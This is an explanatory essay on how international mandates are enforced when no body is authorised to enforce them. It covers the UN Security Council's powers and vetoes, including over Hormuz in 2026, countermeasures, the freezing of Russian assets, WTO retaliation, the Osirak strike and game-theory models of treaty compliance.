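# Enforcing international agreements that require restraint when no body is authorised to enforce them

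## What an international mandate without an enforcer is

On 11 March 2026 the fifteen-member United Nations Security Council demanded that Iran immediately stop its attacks on Jordan and the six Arab Gulf states. Thirteen members voted for *Resolution 2817* (2026), and China and Russia abstained. The Council named no state or body to act if Iran refused, and it attached no penalty. Four weeks later Iran was still blocking the Strait of Hormuz, and Bahrain was again asking the Council to demand a halt to Iranian attacks, as Lederer and Amiri reported in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026). In late July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still calling for navigation rights in the strait to be restored, according to Arab News' *Hormuz, Red Sea crises pull Middle East into ‘widening circle of confrontation’* (2026). The United States and Israel were at war with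 Iran in the first weeks after the resolution, but they had started fighting on 28 February, before the Council's demand, and were not acting on its authority.

A mandate is a demand, in a treaty or a Security Council resolution, that a state or an armed group do something or refrain from it. An authorised enforcer is a body or state with the legal power to impose consequences on whoever breaks the mandate. Police and courts usually enforce the laws within a country, but international mandates often have no enforcer. Many treaties don't provide for one, and the Security Council has the power to authorise one but often doesn't. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on “Bridging the Implementation Gap”* (2026), a briefing from an organisation that follows the Council's work, says that resolutions frequently go unimplemented because of a lack of political will, operational inefficiency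 or a lack of resources.

### The Charter's machinery

The legal duty to obey the Security Council comes from Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, in which all 193 members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions, even those they voted against.

Under Article 27, a decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention is not a veto, which is how Resolution 2817 passed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, Russia had blocked 162 resolutions by August 2026, including the Soviet years, and the United States 95, while France and Britain have not used the veto since 1989.

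Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. The rule doesn't apply to votes under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself or a friendly state.

Chapter VII begins with Article 39, under which the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 40, it may first call for provisional measures, and it must take account of any failure to comply with them. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications or breaking off diplomatic relations. Under Article 42, the Council may use air, sea or land forces, including for blockades, if it considers that Article 41 measures would be inadequate or if they have already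 proved so, which means it does not have to try sanctions first.

Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, each member undertook to make troops, assistance and facilities available when the Security Council called for them, under special agreements that the Council was to negotiate "as soon as possible". Article 45 added national air contingents for urgent action, and Article 47 created a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, to direct the forces. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement, so the Council has the legal power to use force but no standing force.

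The UN Security Council depends on willing states to carry out its decisions. It can oblige every member to impose sanctions, but the customs officers and bank regulators who enforce them answer to national governments. When it authorises force, it gives states permission to act, which they need not use. The resolution usually permits "all necessary means", which diplomats understand to include military action. Al-Monitor's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) notes that such permissions are rare. Bahrain and its neighbours sought one in the spring of 2026, hoping it would help them assemble a coalition of naval powers, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia and China Veto UN Security Council Resolution on Hormuz Security* (2026). Even with that permission, they would still have had to find the ships.

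Most of the apparent ways to bypass the Security Council still depend on it. If a state ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the winning side appeal to the Council, which may act "if it deems necessary". The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, can suspend or expel a state only on the Council's recommendation. The Assembly now debates every veto, and Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes its debate on 1 October 2026. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, and Article 11 requires it to refer any question that needs action to the Council.

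One modest exception is Article 19, under which a member that falls two full years behind on its dues automatically loses its vote in the Assembly unless the Assembly decides otherwise. States also keep some remedies, chiefly self-defence against armed attack and countermeasures. Countermeasures are non-forcible acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's breach.

### Absent, blocked, or without means

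The complaint that "the UN did nothing" can refer to any of three failures, which have different cures.

Some international mandates, such as Resolution 2817, never authorise anyone to enforce them. In that resolution, the Council issued condemnations, demands and calls for action, and took note of states' existing right to defend their ships. The resolution included no enforcement provision, so the lack of enforcement was not due to vetoes or a shortage of money.

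Sometimes a body has the authority to act but one of its own members prevents it, as happened next over Hormuz. Bahrain's first draft would have let states use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open. China, Russia and France objected to approving force, so the sponsors first limited the permission to defensive means and then removed the authorisation altogether. The final text only encouraged interested states to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorting merchant ships. On 7 April Russia and China vetoed that too, with eleven members in favour and two abstaining. Lederer and Amiri doubted, probably rightly, that the final text would have affected the war even if the Council had adopted it. Most of the veto's effect came before the vote, when the sponsors removed the authorisation in the hope of avoiding it.

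China's ambassador, Fu Cong, defended his country's veto in the General Assembly, saying that Council resolutions must not lend legitimacy to unauthorised military operations or give a licence to use force, according to the United Nations' *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO*. He and his Russian colleague, whose country also cast a veto, blamed the United States and Israel for starting the war. Their argument may be self-serving, but if no member could block the Council, a majority could turn it against any state.

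Sometimes a body has the authority and nobody is blocking it, but it lacks the money, staff or troops. The Security Council has long been an example, since Article 42 of the UN Charter lets it use force but states have never concluded the Article 43 agreements that would supply it with troops. When China and Pakistan called an informal Council meeting in June 2026 on unimplemented resolutions, Security Council Report expected speakers to cite the UN's fiscal crisis as one of the reasons.

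In practice, a lack of means is hard to separate from a lack of will, because the UN has only the means its members choose to provide. A mission may be short of troops because governments would rather it failed quietly than vote against it in public. A rough test is to ask whether changing a single vote would start enforcement. If it would, somebody is blocking enforcement. If the vote has already passed and nothing has happened, the problem is a lack of means or of willingness to provide them.

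### Binding decisions and exhortations

Only some of what the Security Council adopts creates a legal duty, and governments have an interest in arguing about which parts do. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, on Namibia. The UN had ended South Africa's right to administer the territory, but South Africa had stayed. In Resolution 276 of 1970, the Council declared its continued presence illegal and called upon all states to refrain from dealings inconsistent with that declaration. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences followed.

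The Court rejected the objection that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII, finding nothing in the Charter to support it. Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without qualification and stands outside Chapter VII. Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement measures binding, so the narrow reading would make Article 25 redundant. The Court also rejected the objection that the Council had only exhorted. It held that whether a resolution is binding must be judged case by case, from its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other circumstances that help. It found that the key paragraphs of Resolution 276 bound every member of the UN. Council decisions, it added, bind even Council members that vote against them and states that have no seat there. The judges held by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to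 withdraw, and by eleven to four that other members had to avoid dealings that would support its presence or imply that it was legal.

Lawyers often shorten this to a rule about verbs. As Safia Southey sets it out in Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026), "decides" is binding, "calls upon" is a recommendation, and lawyers dispute the force of "demands". This is a useful rule of thumb, but context can make a milder verb binding. In the Namibia case, one of the paragraphs that the Court held binding opens with "Calls upon".

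Southey concludes that Resolution 2817 is probably binding, although the Council did not cite Chapter VII in it. She also points out that the US position is awkward. In March 2024 the State Department called a Council resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza non-binding, but in 2026 the United States relied on the authority of a text whose main verb was also "demand". The question is still open, because more cautious scholars require a clear link to Chapter VII before they call a resolution binding.

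The answer matters less to whether anyone will enforce a mandate than the amount of legal argument over it suggests. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice acknowledged that calling a situation illegal does not by itself end it. The court left the choice of further measures to the UN's political organs, which in practice meant the Security Council, where permanent members could veto them. The opinion was only advisory, as the South African government often pointed out, and South Africa remained in Namibia until 1990.

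### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Counting the states that obey a mandate is a poor way to judge it, because some would have behaved the same way without it. After 1971, for example, every UN member had a duty to abstain from economic dealings with South Africa over Namibia that might entrench its hold on the territory. A small country with no trade or mining company there, and no plans for either, would have complied fully from the first day, even though the mandate changed nothing it did.

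Compliance, effectiveness and depth are distinct, and a mandate can have one without another. Compliance is conduct that matches what the mandate demands, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change in conduct that the mandate caused. Depth is how far the mandate asks a party to depart from what it would have done anyway. For the small country, compliance was perfect, but effectiveness and depth were both zero.

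Suppose a second country would have done 100 units of forbidden business a year without the mandate, and does 60 under it. The country is violating the mandate, but the mandate's depth for that country is 100 and its effect is 40. That reduction of 40 units does more for the mandate's purpose than any amount of obedience from states with nothing to give up. The figure of 100 has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what the country would have done without the mandate. Every claim about effectiveness rests on an estimate of this kind.

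The Council seems to have understood that the mandate required more of some states than of others. Resolution 276 addressed all states but singled out those with "economic and other interests in Namibia". The mandate required most of South Africa, which was to give up a territory it held and meant to keep, and South Africa did not comply at all. A tally across all UN members would have shown a very high rate of compliance with the Namibia mandate, even though the state whose compliance mattered most had refused.

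### Finding, deciding, and imposing a consequence

Enforcement involves three tasks: finding a possible violation, deciding whether it is one, and imposing a consequence. Within a state, these fall to police, courts and bailiffs. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can do all three. It may investigate a dispute (Article 34), determine that a breach of the peace exists (Article 39), and order sanctions or force (Articles 41 and 42). A veto in the Council can therefore block any of the three.

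The UN sanctions on Iran show what happens when the jobs are separated. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council suspended its sanctions, subject to a "snapback" procedure that restores them unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025. The sanctions returned on 27 September, so a consequence exists, at least on paper. The restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

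The snapback also provided for a panel of independent experts to investigate sanctions violations and report them to a Council committee, with no power to punish anyone. The panel never started work. China and Russia rejected eight candidates in April 2026 and vetoed an extension of the panel's term on 17 September, when the vote was again eleven to two with two abstentions, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports. The American delegate said that the panel would have exposed forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners. Britain accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine, which, if true, means that Russia could veto a panel that would have investigated it.

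The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, can report without the Security Council's permission. But its inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency puts the most sensitive part of the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent considered weapons-grade.

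The process for deciding whether a state has violated the sanctions is weaker still. In mid-September the sanctions committee had no chair and could do no work, because Council members had failed all year to agree on who should lead which committee. Behind this is a deeper dispute about whether the sanctions are still in force, which better inspectors would not settle. Russia and China reject the snapback as invalid and hold that the sanctions lapsed for good on 18 October 2025, while Britain says that they bind every member of the UN. Britain would therefore regard a shipment of arms as a violation even though Russia regarded it as ordinary trade.

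On the day of the September veto, the US Treasury and State Departments announced their own measures against two companies they accuse of helping Iran evade sanctions. These measures did not require a Council vote.

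## What states may lawfully do when no body enforces

The United States could sanction those two companies on its own because a state is generally free to refuse to do business with foreigners. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but legal act retorsion. The International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, gave embargoes, cuts in voluntary aid and limits on diplomatic relations as examples in the report that contains its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Retorsion breaks no promise, so it requires no prior breach by the other side and no warning, and it need not be proportionate.

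Without a further legal justification, a state can withhold only what it doesn't owe. When European Community members banned Argentine imports in 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the ban conflicted with their commitments under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Governments then argued over whether the agreement's national-security exception covered it. As two countries promise each other more cooperation, each could hurt the other more by withdrawing it, but a larger share is owed and can't be withdrawn without such a justification.

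### Suspending the treaty

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives states one justification for suspending or terminating a treaty, which is a "material breach" by another party. A party commits a material breach when it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the victim may suspend or terminate it. If it has more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

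Article 60 has a further rule for treaties in which one party's breach radically changes every party's position. Arms limits are the usual example. If one of ten states that have renounced a weapon starts to build it, each of the other nine may suspend its own promise. Suspension is a poor way to preserve a mandate, because the nine regain their freedom to build and the violator keeps its weapon. The threat of suspension may still deter a state that values the others' restraint more than the weapon.

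A state also has to wait for the breach. In May 1992 Hungary tried to terminate a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia for a joint system of dams on the Danube, citing Czechoslovakia's plan to divert the river on its own territory. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia had built the works but had not yet diverted the water, and so had not broken the treaty. If the forbidden act is quick and hard to undo, a right to respond that begins only with the breach may come too late.

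### Countermeasures

A state that takes a countermeasure temporarily breaks a treaty that remains in force, to press another state to comply. Articles 49 to 53 of the International Law Commission's text set out when the other state's earlier breach excuses this. The breach must have actually occurred, and the injured state must direct its response at the state that committed it. The injured state must first call on the violator to stop and repair the damage, then give notice of its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice for urgent steps, such as freezing bank deposits that the violator could withdraw. The injured state must suspend its measures if the breach has stopped and a court with binding authority has the case, and must end them once the violator has complied.

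The response need not concern the same subject as the breach, so a state could respond to a breach of a fishing treaty by withholding aircraft landing rights. But Article 51 requires the response to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how grave the breach was and what rights were at stake.

Judges can only estimate whether a countermeasure is proportionate to the breach it answers. In the 1970s France refused to let Pan Am change to a different-sized aircraft in London on its flights from the American west coast to Paris. The United States responded by ordering Air France to stop all its flights to Los Angeles, which would have cost the French carrier more than Pan Am was losing. An arbitral tribunal still found that the order was not clearly disproportionate, because the dispute involved a principle that mattered to US aviation agreements with many countries.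 The tribunal acknowledged that its assessment was very approximate.

In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had broken its treaty with Czechoslovakia by abandoning its part of the work. But it held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was a disproportionate response, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a resource that belonged to both countries.

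However serious the breach, a state may not take countermeasures that use force, violate fundamental human rights or break the humanitarian rules against reprisals. It must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and embassies. The International Law Commission reasoned that diplomats would otherwise be, in effect, hostages for their governments' conduct.

Countermeasures are a limited deterrent because their purpose is to induce compliance, not to punish. A state that cheats, stops when caught and compensates its victims faces no further countermeasures. A government that takes them also acts at its own risk, because it commits a breach itself if it is wrong about the original one. Often no court will settle that question beforehand.

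### When the state acting is not the injured one

A state injured by a breach may have little to withhold from the state responsible, even when friendly states have a great deal. Whether those states may take countermeasures on its behalf is one of the most disputed questions in this area of law.

Whether uninjured states may take countermeasures matters less for treaties of mutual restraint. Under Article 42 of the 2001 articles, every party counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of them all, which is close to the test in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. Any party to an arms limit could therefore claim the right to take countermeasures against a violator. The dispute concerns duties owed to the whole world, such as the ban on aggression, where only one state may suffer the attack. Article 48 lets any state demand that the aggressor stop, but does not settle whether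 that state may break its own obligations to back up the demand.

Governments have sometimes suspended other states' treaty rights in response to repression. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States suspended Soviet and Polish airlines' landing rights without following the procedures in its aviation treaties. In 1998 European states banned Yugoslav flights over the repression in Kosovo. Britain first planned to give the year's notice that its agreement with Yugoslavia required, but then stopped the flights at once. It made the weak legal argument that President Milošević, because of his human rights record, had forfeited his government's right to the notice "on moral and political grounds".

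In 2000 the International Law Commission drafted an article that would have let any state take countermeasures against serious breaches of duties owed to everyone. Governments were divided, and China warned that the article would give powerful states a pretext. The Commission instead adopted Article 54, which was based on a British suggestion and leaves the matter open. The Commission found state practice sparse and saw "no clearly recognized entitlement" to take such countermeasures.

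After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the question of what states may lawfully do when no body enforces an agreement became central to diplomacy again. Within days, Western governments froze the Russian central bank reserves held in their jurisdictions, which Janig's *State immunity from non judicial measures of constraint* values at around €300 billion. These governments controlled the reserves, although the injured state was Ukraine.

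Whether those states need an excuse depends on state immunity, the rule that protects one state and its property from another state's courts. Wuerth (2023), in *Central Bank Immunity Sanctions and Sovereign Wealth Funds*, argued that a freeze ordered by a government involves no judicial power, so immunity doesn't apply. Moiseienko (2023), in *Legal*, also treated the difference between executive and judicial freezing as central. Other scholars think immunity covers government orders too, and a paper for the Council of Europe notes that a 2004 UN convention lists central bank property among the assets protected by immunity. If immunity does cover government orders, the freeze breached Russia's rights, and the governments need to excuse it under the disputed doctrine of third-party countermeasures. Kamminga (2023) considered the freeze permissible under that doctrine, as a way to stop a serious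 case of aggression.

Confiscation is harder to defend, because countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible and a government that has spent the money cannot easily return it. Kamminga and Wuerth agree that confiscation could not count as a countermeasure. Kamminga thinks it might still be a lawful way to repair the damage, and cites recent Canadian legislation in support. Wuerth thinks some of the proposals would violate Russia's immunity.

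The European Union has so far spent most of the proceeds from the Russian assets but kept the principal. Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository, holds €204 billion of the assets and by August 2026 had transferred €8 billion of the proceeds to the EU to support Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). EU officials told the newspaper that using the principal was their least desired option.

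For years, as Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) explains, EU governments had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. In December 2025 they removed that weakness by voting, by majority and under powers meant for economic emergencies, to ban transfers indefinitely. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), the ban will end when Russia stops the war, pays reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy.

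The regulation describes the ban as temporary and reversible, as a countermeasure should be. But it justifies the ban by economic harm to Europe, and its recitals claim no right to enforce the law against aggression on Ukraine's behalf. Customary law develops from what states do in the belief that the law permits it, so governments that freeze €200 billion and call it economic policy add little to the case for third-party countermeasures.

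The EU regulation freezing the Russian central bank's assets carries legal risk. The bank has challenged it in the EU's General Court, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). A Moscow court has also awarded the bank about €200 billion in damages from Euroclear, which contests the claim, according to Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026).

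Freezing Russia's money for more than four years has not induced it to withdraw. The freeze may still limit what Russia can spend on the war, since the Council of the European Union expects that Russia would spend any returned money directly on it.

### Enforcement by exclusion

Frozen reserves, embargoes and suspended landing rights all work by withholding something the violator wants. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) built a general theory of law enforcement on this, in answer to sceptics who say that international law isn't really law because it has no police. They argued that the sceptics treat the modern state, which enforces its own rules by physical force, as the only model of a legal system. Medieval Iceland had no police either and relied on private people to enforce its law, and the medieval Church could excommunicate offenders. Hathaway and Shapiro argued that international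 law likewise leaves enforcement to outside parties, usually states, which shut the violator out of the benefits of cooperation.

The simplest form of outcasting is to stop giving the violator whatever it has stopped giving you. This does not work when a treaty protects something public, because a state cannot sensibly respond to pollution by polluting, or to torture by torturing. In such cases, the treaty's drafters can attach a separate benefit and let members withdraw that instead, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does with trade. If exclusion burdens the states that carry it out, drafters can make it mandatory. If victims are too weak to exclude a violator, drafters can have the other members take part. If members are likely to exclude others too readily, drafters can require a ruling first.

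Hathaway and Shapiro make a good case that international law has a means of enforcement, which is to exclude violators from the benefits of cooperation, but they acknowledge its limits. It does little against a country as isolated as Burma was when they wrote, because other states have few benefits left to withdraw. It fails when nobody detects the violation. Too much exclusion can also destroy the cooperation it is meant to protect. Exclusion sometimes has to be backed by force as well. A port may forbid a substandard oil tanker to sail, but if the crew ignores the order, somebody has to stop the ship.

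### Retaliation with the WTO's permission

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has turned exclusion into a formal procedure. Its members gave up the right to retaliate over trade without permission. A member with a complaint takes it to a panel, and either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven. The membership then adopts the ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

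If the loser doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the winner can ask to withdraw trade benefits equal to the harm it is suffering. Arbitrators set the amount if the loser objects. The membership approves the request under the same reversed voting rule, so a single opponent cannot block it, as with the snapback of UN sanctions. But WTO remedies generally don't cover past harm, so a government can keep an illegal tariff for the several years a case takes without owing anything for that period.

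The threat of retaliation can work. In 2002 the United States put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. It lost at the WTO Appellate Body in November 2003, and the European Union was ready to put retaliatory duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs the next month. American firms that bought steel had also been lobbying against the tariffs, so the threat was probably not the only reason.

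The United States later disabled the procedure without leaving the WTO. Appointments to the Appellate Body need consensus, and the United States blocked new ones, complaining that the body's members had exceeded their powers. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now block a ruling by appealing it. The case then stops before the question of retaliation arises. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the European Union had won a panel ruling against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

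Under a 2020 arrangement, the European Union, China and other WTO members settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate without the WTO's permission when an opponent blocks a case with an appeal that the WTO cannot hear. That may be understandable, but it makes the EU the judge of its own case again, which the WTO's founders wanted to prevent.

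### Excluding a state that others cannot do without

Even a working procedure gives unequal protection. Antigua won a WTO case against American restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend intellectual-property obligations worth $21 million a year, for instance by ceasing to protect American copyrights. By 2011 it had not done so. Antigua had far more to lose from a quarrel than the United States did. Hathaway and Shapiro point out that the United States supplied 58.2 percent of Antigua's imports in 2007, bought 23.5 percent of its exports and provided much of its security.

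The main objection to relying on exclusion is that the more a state contributes to an arrangement, the more everyone else loses by expelling it, so the states best able to do harm are the hardest to punish. Even wealthy states suffer when they exclude others. EU governments spent more than €365 billion between 2022 and 2024 on shielding households and firms from high energy prices. Sanctions were not the only cause of that spending, but it gives an idea of how exposed an importer can be when its relations with a major supplier break down.

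Exclusion works better when more states take part, because the violator loses more and has fewer ways around it. But each state also has a reason to leave it to others. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore Russia's aggression, but only a minority of states imposed sanctions. Making exclusion mandatory would address this, but states would have to agree to it beforehand, and powerful states would have to accept a rule that might later exclude them.

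### Force, and the strike on Osirak

If exclusion fails, another state's breach of a treaty still does not entitle a state to use force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force, and the accepted exceptions are Security Council authorisation and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". If a treaty breach were also an exception, any government could justify an attack by accusing another state of one.

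On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq had renounced nuclear weapons by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting the site. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, condemning the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and declaring that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel but called on it to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection, which Israel has never fully done.

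Israel had a serious argument that it attacked Iraq's reactor in self-defence. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948, never signed an armistice and still considered itself at war. The Israeli government was convinced that the reactor was meant for making bombs, and said that diplomacy had failed. It expected the reactor to start up within months, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right of self-defence, and many lawyers read this as including an older right to strike first when an attack is imminent and nothing else will stop it. A state that waits for a nuclear attack may not survive to defend itself.

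It is difficult to show that an Iraqi attack was imminent, because Iraq had no bomb in 1981 and, on most estimates, was years away from one. Accepting Israel's argument would mean allowing a state to strike because it may soon lose the chance to prevent a possible attack, rather than because an attack is imminent. Many states could make the same argument about a rival's weapons programme. The United States joined the condemnation on narrower grounds. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that Israel had failed to exhaust peaceful means, which left open whether a later strike could have been lawful.

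After the raid, Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in secret, and inspectors discovered the scale of the effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. The argument over preventive strikes has continued, most recently over the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

### Ways around a blocked Council

In November 1950, during the Korean War, the UN General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which lets it recommend collective measures when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. These measures can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine Council members or a majority of the UN's members can call an emergency session of the Assembly for this purpose. Permanent members cannot veto the Council's vote to call one because it is procedural.

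The procedure had its best-known success in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Council action over their joint invasion of Egypt with Israel. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and set up a peacekeeping force, which Egypt agreed to host. Britain and France left within two months. But the United States had also refused to support the falling pound until Britain withdrew, and that probably influenced the British government more than the Assembly's vote did.

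In 1962 the International Court of Justice confirmed that the Assembly could organise peacekeeping with the consent of the states concerned, but held that only the Council could order coercive action. An emergency session can declare publicly that a state has broken the law. In November 2022 the Assembly recognised Russia's responsibility for its war and encouraged the creation of a compensation mechanism, as Just Security's *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine* recounts. Governments that want to act can cite such a finding, but the Assembly cannot compel reluctant governments to join them.

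Article 94 of the Charter lets the winner of a case at the International Court of Justice turn to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto enforcement there. In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming and training the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and by mining Nicaraguan harbours. It rejected the American claim to be defending El Salvador and held that the United States owed reparations. The United States, which had withdrawn from the proceedings the year before, denied that the Court had jurisdiction.

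Nicaragua invoked Article 94 that October. Eleven Council members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance with the judgment, three abstained and the United States vetoed it. The United States could vote despite being a party to the dispute, because the duty to abstain applies to decisions under Chapter VI and Article 94 is in Chapter XIV. In November the General Assembly also called for compliance, to no effect.

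Nicaragua could still have taken countermeasures, but the United States had already imposed a trade embargo on it in 1985, so Nicaragua had little left to withhold. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, on better terms with the United States, dropped the case without receiving the reparations.

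## When theory says restraint will hold

A state that suffers a breach may lawfully suspend the treaty, take countermeasures or stop doing business with the violator. Whether the threat of these responses deters a government depends on how much it would gain by cheating, how soon the others would respond and how much it cares about the years that follow. Economists and political scientists study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They call an agreement self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach.

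### Two rivals and a threat

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival states have promised each other not to build a certain weapon. In each round, which might be a year, each state keeps its promise or cheats. Each then gets a payoff, a number that stands for how well its government thinks it has done. If both keep their promises, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0.

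If the two sides play only once, both cheat. Each does better by cheating whatever the rival does (5 instead of 3 if the rival complies, 1 instead of 0 if it cheats), so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by complying.

Repeated interaction lets states threaten to punish cheating. Under a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, each state keeps its promise until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. The strategy's success depends on the discount factor, *d*, which is the value a government puts on a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

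Keeping the promise brings 3 in every round, worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint therefore holds if

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, and so

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what the cheater gains in a round before the other side responds, and the denominator is how far the cheater's payoff falls after that response.

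Few governments value next year at less than half of this one, so most would meet a threshold of 0.5 if the discount factor measured only patience. It also has to cover the chance that the arrangement will collapse for some other reason. A government that values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's, and sees a one-in-five chance of collapse, has a discount factor of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

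Delay makes the test harder. Suppose the cheater collects 5 for *k* rounds before its rival finds out and responds. The same algebra then gives

*d*^*k* ≥ 0.5.

*d* must be at least 0.71 with a lag of two rounds, about 0.84 with four, and about 0.92 with eight. The threat would deter the government with a discount factor of 0.76 if its rival responded within two rounds, but not if the rival took three.

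Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived a condition of the same form for treaties in general. His lag includes the time to respond to a breach as well as the time to detect it. If detection and response were instantaneous, he noted, cheating would bring no short-term gain and there would be no enforcement problem. By this measure, the lag for a WTO member with an illegal tariff is very long because the WTO's procedure is slow.

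Detection may also be uncertain. If the rival has a probability *p* of catching the cheating in any given round, restraint requires *d* to be at least 1/(1 + *p*). The threshold is 0.5 when detection is certain and rises to 0.8 when the chance of detection is one in four. Much of the theory assumes that international bodies supply the information that threats of retaliation depend on. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, complained that scholars had made little effort to specify how.

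Under a grim trigger, one false alarm also ends cooperation for good. States could agree to punish for a few rounds and then start again, but a milder threat deters less. With these payoffs, a cheater gains 2 this year and loses 2 next year if the punishment lasts one round, which won't deter any state that discounts the future at all. Two rounds are enough if *d* is at least 0.62. Greater uncertainty about who did what makes a mild punishment more necessary but also less reliable.

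### When the cheater wins for good

So far, a rival that discovers the cheating can still push the cheater's payoff down to 1. That may not be true if cheating brings a decisive advantage, such as a weapon that lets its owner dictate terms. Suppose that after the others respond, the cheater still gets *w* in each round instead of 1. The condition becomes

*d*^*k* ≥ 2/(5 − *w*).

If *w* is 2, the right-hand side rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If *w* is 3, it reaches 1, and no government that discounts the future can satisfy the condition. If *w* is above 3, the cheater is better off than under the treaty even after the response, so no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile.

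Patience helps sustain an ordinary treaty, but it makes cheating more tempting when the cheater keeps its 5 for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 to a government and cheating is worth 50. With a discount factor of 0.95, the figures are 60 and 100. A government with no wish to dominate anyone may also cheat, because it would otherwise risk being the side that gets 0 for ever.

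Fearon treated a milder version of this fear as a problem of commitment. A state may turn down a deal that benefits both sides because the other would grow stronger from it and cannot commit to not exploiting that strength later. He found little evidence that this fear had driven the trade disputes in which other scholars claimed to see it. That is a good reason to doubt that it drives tariff talks, but a tariff concession rarely lets one state coerce another. Fearon's earlier article, *Rationalist explanations for war*, traced some wars to states' inability to commit themselves to a bargain that both would prefer to fighting.

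The remaining hope is for rivals to act before the advantage is complete. If a forbidden weapon takes six years to build and rivals would notice after two, they have four years to stop it. But they have to prevent the violation rather than punish it afterwards, perhaps against the will of a state that expects to win. Israel reasoned this way before it bombed Osirak.

### A treaty among a hundred countries

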